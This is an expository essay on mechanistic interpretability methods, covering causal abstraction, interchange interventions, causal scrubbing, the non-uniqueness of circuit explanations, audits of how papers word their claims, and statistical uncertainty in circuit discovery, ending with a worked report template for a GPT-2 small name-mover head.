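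Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a more detailed one. Geiger and colleagues compare neural networks to the weather or an economy, where researchers group a great many small variables into a few large ones. To test a claim about a head, a researcher first writes the proposed algorithm as a small causal model. For the claim that head A adds the first two digits, the equations are:

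P = x + y

answer = P + z

The researcher maps P to head A's output and then makes the same change in both systems:

1. Choose a base prompt and a source prompt.
2. Run the algorithm on the base prompt, but set P to its value on the source prompt.
3. Run the network on the base prompt, but set head A's output to its value on the source prompt.
4. Compare the two answers.

This procedure is an *interchange intervention*. Step 3 is ordinary activation patching. The new part is that the algorithm predicts exactly which answer the patched network should give, whereas a measured effect only shows that the answer moved. With the base prompt 1, 2, 3, two different source prompts give:

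| Source prompt | Algorithm | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 6 | (4 + 2) + 3 = 9 | 6 + 3 = 9, pass | 4 + 5 = 9, pass |
| 4, 5, 6 | (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12, pass | 4 + 5 = 9, fail |

The second model passes the first swap only because y is 2 in both prompts, so this swap can't show whether head A carries y. The second swap changes y as well, and the second model fails it.

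*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the two answers agree:

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[ M(b; A = A(s)) = G(b; P = P(s)) ]

b and s are the base and source prompts, M is the network, G is the algorithm, N is the number of prompt pairs, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The first model has an IIA of 1. The second passes only when y is the same in both prompts, so its IIA is 0.1 if the digits run from 0 to 9 and 0.5 if they are only 0 or 1. An IIA therefore means little unless we know which prompts were used and what score a wrong algorithm would get on them.

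A failed swap also doesn't show whether the algorithm or the mapping is wrong. In the second model, no head's output equals x + y, but an algorithm that computes Q = y + z and then adds x to get the answer has an IIA of 1 when Q is mapped to head B.

The researcher can also swap only the part of a head's output that lies in a particular subspace, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). Geiger and colleagues call this swap a distributed interchange intervention.

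### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced a related test called causal scrubbing. It swaps in values that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right, and checks whether the model performs as well as before. An interchange intervention instead swaps in a different value and checks whether the answer changes as predicted.

Suppose we hypothesize that head A carries only x + y and head B carries only z. Replacing head A's output on 1, 2, 3 with its output on 2, 1, 7 should then leave the answer unchanged, since x + y is 3 in both cases. The answer stays at 6 in the first model but becomes 2 + 5 = 7 in the second, so the hypothesis fails for the second model.

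The full method works backwards from the answer through the network. For each part that the hypothesis mentions, it draws another prompt on which the corresponding variable has the same value and takes the part's output from there. Parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant get their outputs from random prompts. A common score is the share of the model's performance that survives:

share recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − original loss)

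The random loss comes from pairing each prompt with the model's output on an unrelated prompt. If the loss were 2.5 for the random pairing, 0.9 after scrubbing and 0.5 for the intact model, the hypothesis would recover (2.5 − 0.9)/(2.5 − 0.5), or 80%.

A hypothesis can pass the test even if it attributes too much to a part. For example, the claim that head A carries both x and y, and head B both y and z, would pass in the second model, although head A ignores y. Every replacement for head A comes from a prompt with the same x and y, so the test doesn't check whether y matters there. If the algorithm takes y from head A, an interchange intervention with the source prompt 4, 5, 6 exposes the mistake, because the algorithm gives 12 and the model gives 9.

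### Roles and tokens in Llama 3.1 70B

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* applies this kind of reasoning to heads in a large model. The main experiments use Llama 3.1 70B and prompts with two complete examples of a rule and one incomplete example. In the rule ABA the third item repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. The items are random tokens, so the model can't rely on familiar associations between them. The model gave the right token 95% of the time.

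The proposed algorithm has three stages. *Symbol abstraction heads* in early layers convert each token into its role, A or B. *Symbolic induction heads* in middle layers use the roles in the complete examples to predict the role of the missing item. *Retrieval heads* in later layers find the token with that role in the incomplete example.

An ordinary corrupted prompt would change the roles and the tokens together. The researchers designed two kinds of prompt pair to separate them, shown here with ordinary words in place of random tokens:

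| Prompt | Text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | lamp river lamp / stone music stone / chair fork | chair |
| Abstract partner | river lamp lamp / music stone stone / fork chair | chair |
| Token partner | lamp river lamp / stone music stone / fork chair | fork |

The abstract partner follows the other rule but has the same right answer, whereas the token partner follows the same rule with the last two words exchanged. Patching a head's output at the end of the prompt into the base run should then have different results depending on what the head carries:

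| What the head carries | Patched from abstract partner | Patched from token partner |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the answer | fork | chair |
| The answer itself | chair | fork |

The answer to the abstract partner has role B, and the word with role B in the base prompt's last example is "fork". If a patch from the abstract partner moves the model towards "fork", that is good evidence against simple copying, because "fork" isn't the right answer to either prompt. Each head's score is the rise in the logit of "fork" relative to that of "chair", averaged over versions of the test for both rules.

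The heads with significant scores fell into three groups, and their attention patterns largely matched the proposal:

| Heads | Layers | Effect at | Effective pair | Attend mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | early | the last item of each complete example | abstract | the earlier copy of that item |
| Symbolic induction | middle | the end of the prompt | abstract | the last items of the complete examples |
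| Retrieval | late | the end of the prompt | token | the item to be repeated |

Other measurements add to the patching evidence. The outputs of the abstraction and induction heads resembled one another mainly when the roles matched, even if the tokens differed. The outputs also contained some information about the tokens. But a decoder trained to read the rule from these outputs on one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on a completely different set, which suggests that part of each output represents the rule the same way regardless of the tokens.

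The patching samples were small. An earlier version of *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports patching on 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. The later version adds significance tests that correct for the many heads tested, and extends the patching to 12 more models. Given ten examples, the models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families were nearly perfect at the task and had all three types of head. The four sizes of GPT-2 did poorly and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads.

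The same three stages also appeared in two other tasks, letter-string analogies and verbal analogies, but the roles of individual heads were less consistent across tasks. Head scores on the identity rules and the letter strings had moderate to high correlations, while correlations involving the verbal analogies were lower or negative, including those between antonyms and synonyms. The three-stage scheme therefore has broader support than the label of any particular head.

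### What the prompt pairs leave open

In this task, the first item of an example always has role A and the second always has role B. A head would pass the abstract test whether it carries "role A", "the rule is ABA" or "copy the first item". The study's measurements fit more than one of these descriptions, since the queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads mainly represented an item's position within its example.

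A different prompt could separate some of them. Suppose each example in the base prompt starts with an irrelevant word:

zinc lamp river river / oak stone music music / tin chair fork

Suppose a head's output is patched in from a prompt without the extra words. If the output means "role A", it should move the model towards "chair". If it means "copy the first item", it should move the model towards "tin". A head that counts back from the end would also point to "chair", so telling it apart from a "role A" head would take another version of the test, with the extra word between the two items.

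The symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that Todd and colleagues found behind function vectors. The scores used to identify the two sets correlate at 0.86, while the symbolic induction scores correlate at only 0.11 with a standard score for ordinary induction heads. Saying that a head predicts the role of the next item is different from saying that it carries the current task, but with only two rules to choose from, both descriptions imply much the same result for a patch.

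A newer study shows that one stage of the proposed mechanism can occur without the others. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on the two rules. They found three symbol abstraction heads in the first layer, with the expected patching effects and attention patterns, but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. The transformers instead seemed to keep the last two tokens in separate subspaces of the residual stream and to rotate these subspaces, depending on the rule, so that the output could use the right token. The evidence for the rotation comes from plots and decoders, not interventions, so it is weaker than the evidence for the heads.

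Li and Webb also measured how often they could flip a model to the other rule's answer. At the third token of the example, they subtracted the average activation for one role and added the average for the other, in every layer at once. The flip rate reached 100% both in standard transformers and in a plain feed-forward network with no attention. A high flip rate is therefore evidence that the network uses roles, but not that heads compute them. The comparison isn't exact, because the feed-forward network has no separate token positions and the intervention altered its whole hidden state.

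The flip rate did help detect a shortcut that accuracy had hidden. In some training sets, every token always had the same role, so a model could memorise roles instead of working them out. Models trained on these sets were nearly perfect on ordinary test prompts, but their flip rate was close to 0%, compared with 98% for models trained without this shortcut.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

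Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained feed-forward networks small enough that they could list candidate explanations exhaustively or nearly so. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many algorithms do this, for example:

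(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

They first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. In this network, 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each circuit, they listed every way to label its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations. They found 45,543 labellings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

One set of activations can support several labels. Suppose a neuron outputs (a + b)/2, where a and b are each 0 or 1. Its output is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if outputs above 0.25 count as "true", and AND if the threshold is 0.75.

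They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm. These are a bigger problem for causal abstraction than the 45,543 labellings, which only had to fit recorded activations. Some of the 159 place the same algorithm in different neurons, which Méloux and colleagues also count as a conflict.

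As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

It is unclear how far this problem applies to language models. Networks had fewer explanations as they were trained to compute more functions at once, up to about four, and a language model learns far more than that. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to show why.

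### Rival groups of neurons in language models

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studies the question in pre-trained language models, using neurons in their feed-forward layers instead of heads. The main task uses questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, and then from Simba to Scar.

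For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their values from the simpler question about the main character. For most questions, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer (Simba in this example). Patching 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

| Model | Answers flipped by the full group | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions where two separate subsets each suffice |
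|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1–6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 of 11 | 1–8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 8 of 10 | 1–7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

So when 12 neurons change the answer, a much smaller group often does too, and sometimes each of two groups with no neuron in common does. Such separate groups were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after looking at some of the data.

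Simple addition could explain much of this pattern. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1. If the lead is 5, any six neurons flip the answer, so the group can be split into two halves that are each sufficient. If the lead is 7, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. The measured effects were roughly additive, so two separate groups may contribute interchangeably to one computation. In the XOR network, by contrast, the rival explanations include different algorithms, and in GPT-2 small, some backup heads change their behaviour when the name movers are missing.

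Yavuz's other experiment shows that a group of neurons can pass several tests on questions about capital cities without storing facts about capitals. In Qwen3-0.6B, zero-ablating 12 neurons lowered the logit difference on these questions by 27%, while ablating random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive and carried over to new questions. However, replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same values on every question.

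### When the map does the computing

A head's output is a vector, while a variable in an algorithm may be a digit or a role, so a claim that the head computes the variable needs a function that maps one to the other. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can match any algorithm if this function can be non-linear and arbitrarily complex. They reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on the indirect object task using language models with random weights.

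A powerful enough map can run the algorithm itself. Suppose a layer's state still contains enough information to identify the prompt. The map can then recover the prompt, compute the algorithm's variables, swap one of them and output an internal state that makes the network give the required answer. Every swap succeeds, but this gives no evidence about how the network normally reaches its answer.

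Swapping a whole head's output avoids this objection because it doesn't involve fitting a map. The symbolic-mechanisms study used such swaps, so the objection doesn't apply to its patching results, although its labels for the heads remain open to doubt. The objection applies more to DAS, which trains its subspace to make the swaps succeed. DAS uses a linear map, which limits what the map can compute, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

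### Restriction, transfer and equivalent explanations

Researchers can rule out the most extreme cases by restricting the map to whole heads or linear subspaces, but they must then assume that models store information in that form. A model that stored a role in a curved pattern of activations would fail the test, even if it used the role exactly as the algorithm does.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues doubt that needing one more node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments more than one explanation remained even when they preferred sparse ones. They find it more promising to apply the theory of causal abstraction in full, which would require an explanation to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for each component it leaves out. For a head, this means testing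 the parts of its output that the proposed variable doesn't cover as well as the part it does.

Transfer gives a more practical test. A researcher can fix the mapping on one set of prompts and then try it on new tokens, new wording or a new combination of circumstances. The rival explanations must predict different results for the change. When Li and Webb reversed the tokens' usual roles, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens that had learned fixed roles failed, although they had done well on ordinary prompts. By contrast, the neurons in Yavuz's experiment on capitals carried over to new questions because they behaved the same way on all of them. In the Lion King experiment, each group worked on rephrased versions of its own question but had much weaker effects on the other questions.

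Someone might also accept that several explanations are equally good. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but predict the same observations. Méloux et al. consider this pragmatic view defensible when the aim is to predict or control a model. They interpret the dispute between Makelov et al. and Wu et al. this way, because a subspace found by DAS may be useful for changing a model's answers even if it misdescribes how the model usually produces them.

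This is reasonable if the claim is weakened to match. In the XOR network, one can't say that a particular neuron computes OR if under another perfect explanation it computes AND. But one can still report what all the surviving explanations share. In the Lion King example for Qwen3-1.7B, Yavuz generated text to confirm that four different sets of four neurons each produced "Simba". All four sets included the same two neurons, so a claim about those two is safer than a claim about any one set.

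### Names come before the causal analysis

Researchers must choose a set of variables before they can use causal inference. They have to decide what counts as a treatment before they can define potential outcomes, and what the nodes are before they can draw a graph. Some researchers conclude that every causal claim about a language model rests on a subjective judgement that no formal method can validate. Any choice of variables also limits researchers to testing hypotheses that can be stated in terms of those variables.

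This argument applies to the names we give heads more than to the effects we measure by intervening on them, since anyone can rerun a patch and get the same logits. A claim such as "this head makes the model truthful" requires a judgement about what "truthful" means. It might mean that an answer agrees with the facts, that it agrees with the model's other answers or that it admits uncertainty. Each meaning requires different prompt pairs, which may identify different heads.

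Methods that learn features without labels still depend on human judgement. Someone chooses the training data and the constraints on the features, then looks at examples and decides what to call each feature.

But a subjective choice of name can still have testable consequences. If the heads in Llama 3.1 70B had carried only the answer token, patching from the abstract partner would not have moved the model towards "fork". That result would have counted against the name "role", but patching did move the model towards "fork". The experiment could not show that "role" is better than untested names, such as "first item".

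Other people can check the judgement if researchers publish how they made it. For "truthful", they would publish a written definition, the labelled prompts and how often independent readers agree on the label. If two readers using the definition disagree on 40 of 100 answers, the variable is too vague to support a claim about what a head computes, however precisely researchers measured the head's effect.

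## Matching published claims to the evidence, and what a report should state

In 2026, two groups audited interpretability papers to see how well their claims match their experiments. In *Position*, Lin and Liu checked whether papers stated their assumptions. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims with the kind of evidence offered. Both groups found a gap, but neither established its size.

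### Ten papers without a section on assumptions

Lin and Liu picked ten papers by hand, on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. A single coder read each one and recorded the following:

| What the coder looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A section on identification assumptions | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could have shown an assumption to be false | 0 | 3 | 7 |
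| A validation score used in place of an argument for identification | 5 | 3 | 2 |

A validation score, such as the share of the logit difference that a circuit preserves, measures how well an explanation performs. Lin and Liu argue that such a score shows what happened under an intervention, but not why the result supports one mechanism over another. The two papers that treated these as separate questions were both critiques of existing methods.

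Some of their descriptions of the audited papers are wrong. They write that Wang, Variengien and colleagues patched ten heads in GPT-2 small, but the indirect object circuit has 26. They also criticise that paper for never addressing parallel pathways, although its circuit includes eight backup name movers. These mistakes make their finer judgements less reliable but don't affect the main count, since anyone can check whether a paper has a section on assumptions.

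Two people then independently coded 30 papers, using only the title, abstract, topic, venue and year. Neither found a section on identification assumptions, but nobody can find a section of the main text by reading the abstract. The coders also disagreed a lot. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders agreed in 57% of cases on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, and kappa was 0.26, which implies that chance would have produced about 42% agreement. Depending on how one resolves the disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers put a validation score in place of an argument. On the lower count, only 2 of the 7 activation patching papers did this, so the criticism applies least to the method most often used on heads.

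### Roughly half of the claims, depending on the coder

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers and placed each claim's method and wording separately on Pearl's ladder. In their codebook, "is decodable from" belongs on the first rung, "mediates" on the second, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" on the third. A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher rung than its method.

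Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5%, with a 95% interval of about 44–63%) had a gap between the claim and its evidence. Most gaps were one rung, typically a patching result described with a verb like "performs". Lack of space in abstracts doesn't seem to be the reason, because the rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere.

The audit is about wording, taken at face value. A claim that a model "may encode" something counts the same as a claim that it does. "The circuit" counts as a claim of uniqueness, even if the authors only meant the circuit they had found. Without the 12 gaps that depend entirely on such conventions, the rate falls to 47.0%. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy, and one of their examples of strong wording comes from a paper whose results several groups have replicated.

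Claude Opus 4.5 did the original coding with some human oversight. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then recoded all the claims from a fixed set of instructions. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.66 for the method and 0.56 for the wording. The researchers had set a target of 0.6 in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% with DeepSeek V3 to 66% with Mistral Large, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 42% the second time. The range of 47–54% that Joshi and colleagues call robust looks too narrow given this spread.

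Their codebook and their checklist for authors treat the word "encodes" differently. Under the codebook, a probing result described with this word has a gap of two rungs between claim and evidence. Under the checklist, "X encodes Y" requires only evidence of association, so the same sentence has no gap.

### What is left to assume when every run is possible

Lin and Liu take their demand from econometrics, where authors state the assumptions under which their data can answer a causal question. For example, an economist studying how a training course affects wages can't observe what the workers who took it would have earned without it. The economist might assume that workers with the same measured characteristics would have earned the same on average without the course, whether or not they took it. If that assumption is false, the estimate will be biased, and more data of the same kind will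 make it more precise without removing the bias.

A researcher studying a head can run the model with and without an intervention on it, and can therefore test two of the assumptions that Lin and Liu list for activation patching. One is that patching doesn't activate a parallel pathway, which a researcher can test by holding suspected backup heads fixed, as Gong and colleagues did in GPT-2 small. The other is that the chosen heads account for the whole behaviour, which further ablations can test. Authors who skip these experiments should say so, although the assumptions they leave untested are still testable.

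A complete table of GPT-2 small's logits for every prompt and every possible value of every head would give the logits under any intervention on the heads. Researchers would still have to decide which prompts count as indirect object identification, how much error a simplified description may have, and whether a vector that raises the logit of "Mary" should be called a name. Several descriptions might also fit the table equally well. These are the assumptions that a paper about heads needs to state, along with any about how far the tested prompts represent others.

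Whether a validation score is enough therefore depends on the claim. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside their circuit with averages, and 87% of the logit difference remained. If the claim is only that this much remained, the score is the estimand and there is nothing further to identify. But the score is only part of the evidence needed to claim that the intact model uses this circuit to find the name.

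### Is success on useful tasks enough?

Some researchers prefer not to aim for a full account of the mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on AI safety. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the eventual goal. In a companion post, the team adds that it doesn't need near-complete understanding to have a significant impact. On this view, someone who steers 36 heads to make a model less toxic has to show that toxicity falls and the model keeps its other skills, but doesn't have to know what each head computes.

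Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal mechanisms that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features that failed when the data changed. In a more striking case, reported in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a circuit on one sentence and patched it in another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

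I think the reply is right about the risk but overstates the remedy.

A pragmatist can test the steered model on new topics and new kinds of prompt without identifying the mechanism. Knowing the mechanism is most useful when nobody can run the relevant test in advance, because a researcher who knows what the heads do has some basis for predicting which new circumstances will make the edit fail.

### Fifteen templates and a thousand prompts

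Both kinds of claim usually rest on an average over prompts, and that average describes some population. For Wang and colleagues' task, the population could be further prompts from the same 15 templates or could include other sentence forms, and the uncertainty is different in each case.

Let σ_b be the standard deviation of a head's effect between templates and σ_w the standard deviation within a template. With m templates and n prompts in total, spread evenly, the standard error of the average effect is:

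for new prompts from the same templates: σ_w / √n

for new templates: √(σ_b²/m + σ_w²/n)

Suppose σ_b is 0.6 and σ_w is 1. With 15 templates and 1,000 prompts, the standard errors are 0.03 and 0.16, so the 95% intervals extend about 0.06 and 0.31 either side of the average. Adding templates would narrow the second interval much more than increasing the number of prompts to 10,000, which would leave it almost unchanged.

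A bootstrap gives a similar interval without the formula. The researcher redraws whole templates with replacement, recomputes the average, repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. Joshi and colleagues similarly redrew whole papers in their audit, because claims from the same paper tend to be alike. Even the wider interval applies only to templates similar to the 15, since nobody drew those at random from all English sentences.

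### Circuits that change with the sample

The list of components in a circuit can be much less stable than the average effects it is based on. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that the exact effect of a connection between components in GPT-2 small often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. They conclude that a component's effect is a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property.

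That variation is real, but it leaves little uncertainty about the average. With a standard deviation of half the mean and 1,000 independent prompts, the standard error would be 0.5/√1000, or 1.6% of the mean. Later steps cause larger problems. Fast approximations often pushed the standard deviation above the mean, and when a cut-off determines which components are included, small changes in their scores can produce a different circuit.

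Méloux and colleagues redrew each dataset 100 times and repeated the circuit search in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 for the redrawn datasets, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. It averaged 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts.

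They tentatively suggest 0.8 under redrawing as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This is a harsh standard for small circuits, because two seven-connection circuits that share six connections have an index of only 6/8, or 0.75. Several of the indirect object circuits they found in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct had only six or seven connections. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead seeks a guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the examples.

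Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that circuits often don't carry over to new wording, although the 0.799 suggests that they do so fairly well. They searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between the groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the indirect object and later-year tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

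The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase their subject–verb agreement prompts, so their average leaves out the task where this split appeared. They also averaged scores over many prompts before selecting a circuit, which can hide differences between templates.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is effectively unlimited. But many templates could share a few circuits, as the two groups suggest, so the number of templates alone doesn't show whether a comprehensive circuit is attainable.

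Some of the instability also comes from the approximation and can be avoided. A common method changes the input from corrupted to clean in steps, then multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient across the steps. Wu, Tonin and Cevher instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in that step, and add up the results. Suppose the gradient is 4 in a first step where the activation doesn't move, and 1 in a second step where it rises by 1. The common method gives 1 × 2.5 = 2.5, while theirs gives 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. Circuits from separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least about as much with their method as with the common one, and often more.

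### Looking at the results before the test is over

Researchers often check a result after 100 prompts and add more if it is unclear. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one planned look, and the chance of a miss at some point grows with every extra look. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Amir Asiaee adapts intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. The simplest version divides the permitted error δ among all possible sample sizes n:

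δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

half-width = √( ln(2/δ_n) / (2n) )

The values δ_n add up to δ. For a score between 0 and 1, with δ = 0.05 and 2,000 runs, the half-width is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an interval that is valid only if the results are checked once.

A second version gives a narrower interval when the scores vary little. For each candidate value m of the true average, suppose a gambler starts with a capital of 1. After each score B, the capital is multiplied by 1 + λ(B − m), where the gambler chooses λ before seeing the score. If m is the true average, the bets are fair and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 rules m out. With λ = 0.5, 62 perfect scores in a row rule out an average of 0.90, because 1.05⁶² is about 20.6. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, this method gave a half-width of about 0.005 after 2,000 runs.

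A researcher may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. Suppose the replacement values should come equally often from two kinds of source prompt, with failure rates of 10% and 30%. The true average is 20%. If the researcher draws the second kind 80% of the time, the raw average rises to 26%. Weighting each result by its intended probability divided by its actual probability corrects this:

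0.2 × (0.5/0.2) × 10% + 0.8 × (0.5/0.8) × 30% = 20%

Asiaee limits the size of the weights by always drawing a fixed share of the interventions from the intended distribution. The researcher can then change the rest of the sampling plan after every result without making the answer invalid, but this doesn't necessarily save time. In a comparison on a small image classifier, ordinary random sampling had the lowest median number of runs, both for exposing a poor explanation and for certifying a good one.

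These guarantees hold only if the base prompts are drawn at random from the stated population, which rules out hand-picking difficult ones. Someone who scans all 144 heads and reports the best one must also divide δ by 144 or test that head on new prompts. The score must stay between 0 and 1, which Asiaee ensures by clipping it, but clipping can raise the average. A patch that recovers 40% of the behaviour on half of the prompts and −40% on the other half averages 0% before clipping and 20% after.

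A narrow interval also can't correct a badly chosen experiment. In GPT-2 small, restoring three name movers recovered an estimated 96% of the behaviour. Denoising favours late heads that already contain the answer, so this precise figure isn't evidence that the earlier heads are unimportant. Asiaee says his method addresses estimation, not identification.

### A report on L9H9

Consider the claim "L9H9 moves the name to the output", about one of GPT-2 small's name movers. For its neighbour L9H6, Joshi and colleagues give an example of a modest conclusion: "Intervening on head 9.6 changes IOI behavior under these tested conditions." This is safe, but it doesn't mention names or movement. A report on the stronger claim about L9H9 could state the following before anyone runs the test:

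| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | On indirect object prompts, L9H9's output carries the identity of the indirect object and raises that name's logit |
| Node | L9H9's output at the last token |
| Replacement value | Its output on a source prompt with the same template and subject but a different indirect object |
| Estimand | The average rise in the logit of the source prompt's indirect object, relative to a name in neither prompt |
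| Prompt population | Wang and colleagues' 15 templates and 15 new ones, with random one-token names |
| Uncertainty | 100 prompt pairs per template, with a 95% interval for each set of templates from redrawing whole templates |
| Assumptions | The templates represent the sentences that the claim is about; raising a name's logit is a fair reading of "moves the name"; later layers treat the patched output as they treat the head's usual output |
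| Test that could fail | The whole interval must lie above zero for the old templates and for the new ones |

For example, the base prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the source prompt has "Anna" in place of "Mary". With "Kate" as the unrelated name and ℓ for a logit, the effect on this pair is:

[ℓ(Anna) − ℓ(Kate)] under do(H = h_source) − [ℓ(Anna) − ℓ(Kate)] in the ordinary run

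"Anna" isn't in the base prompt, so later layers couldn't pick out that name if the head signalled only the position of the answer. The comparison is with "Kate" rather than "Mary" because any replacement that destroys information about Mary could lower the "Mary" logit, and "Anna" might then gain relative to "Mary" even if the new output carried no name.

A second test changes only the subject, from "John" to "Paul". If L9H9 carries the indirect object specifically, patching in its output from the changed prompt should not raise "Paul" relative to "Kate".

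Wang and colleagues' copying test makes success on the first test likely, but it didn't involve patching the head's output between prompts. If a test fails, a weaker claim remains:

| Result | Claim that survives |
|---|---|
| "Anna" doesn't rise relative to "Kate" on either set of templates | Giving L9H9 its output from a prompt with three unrelated names lowers the logit difference by 0.294 on average |
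| "Anna" rises on the old templates but not on the new ones | L9H9 carries the indirect object's name in the 15 original templates |
| "Anna" rises on both sets, but "Paul" also rises in the second test | L9H9 carries names from the prompt, and not only the indirect object |
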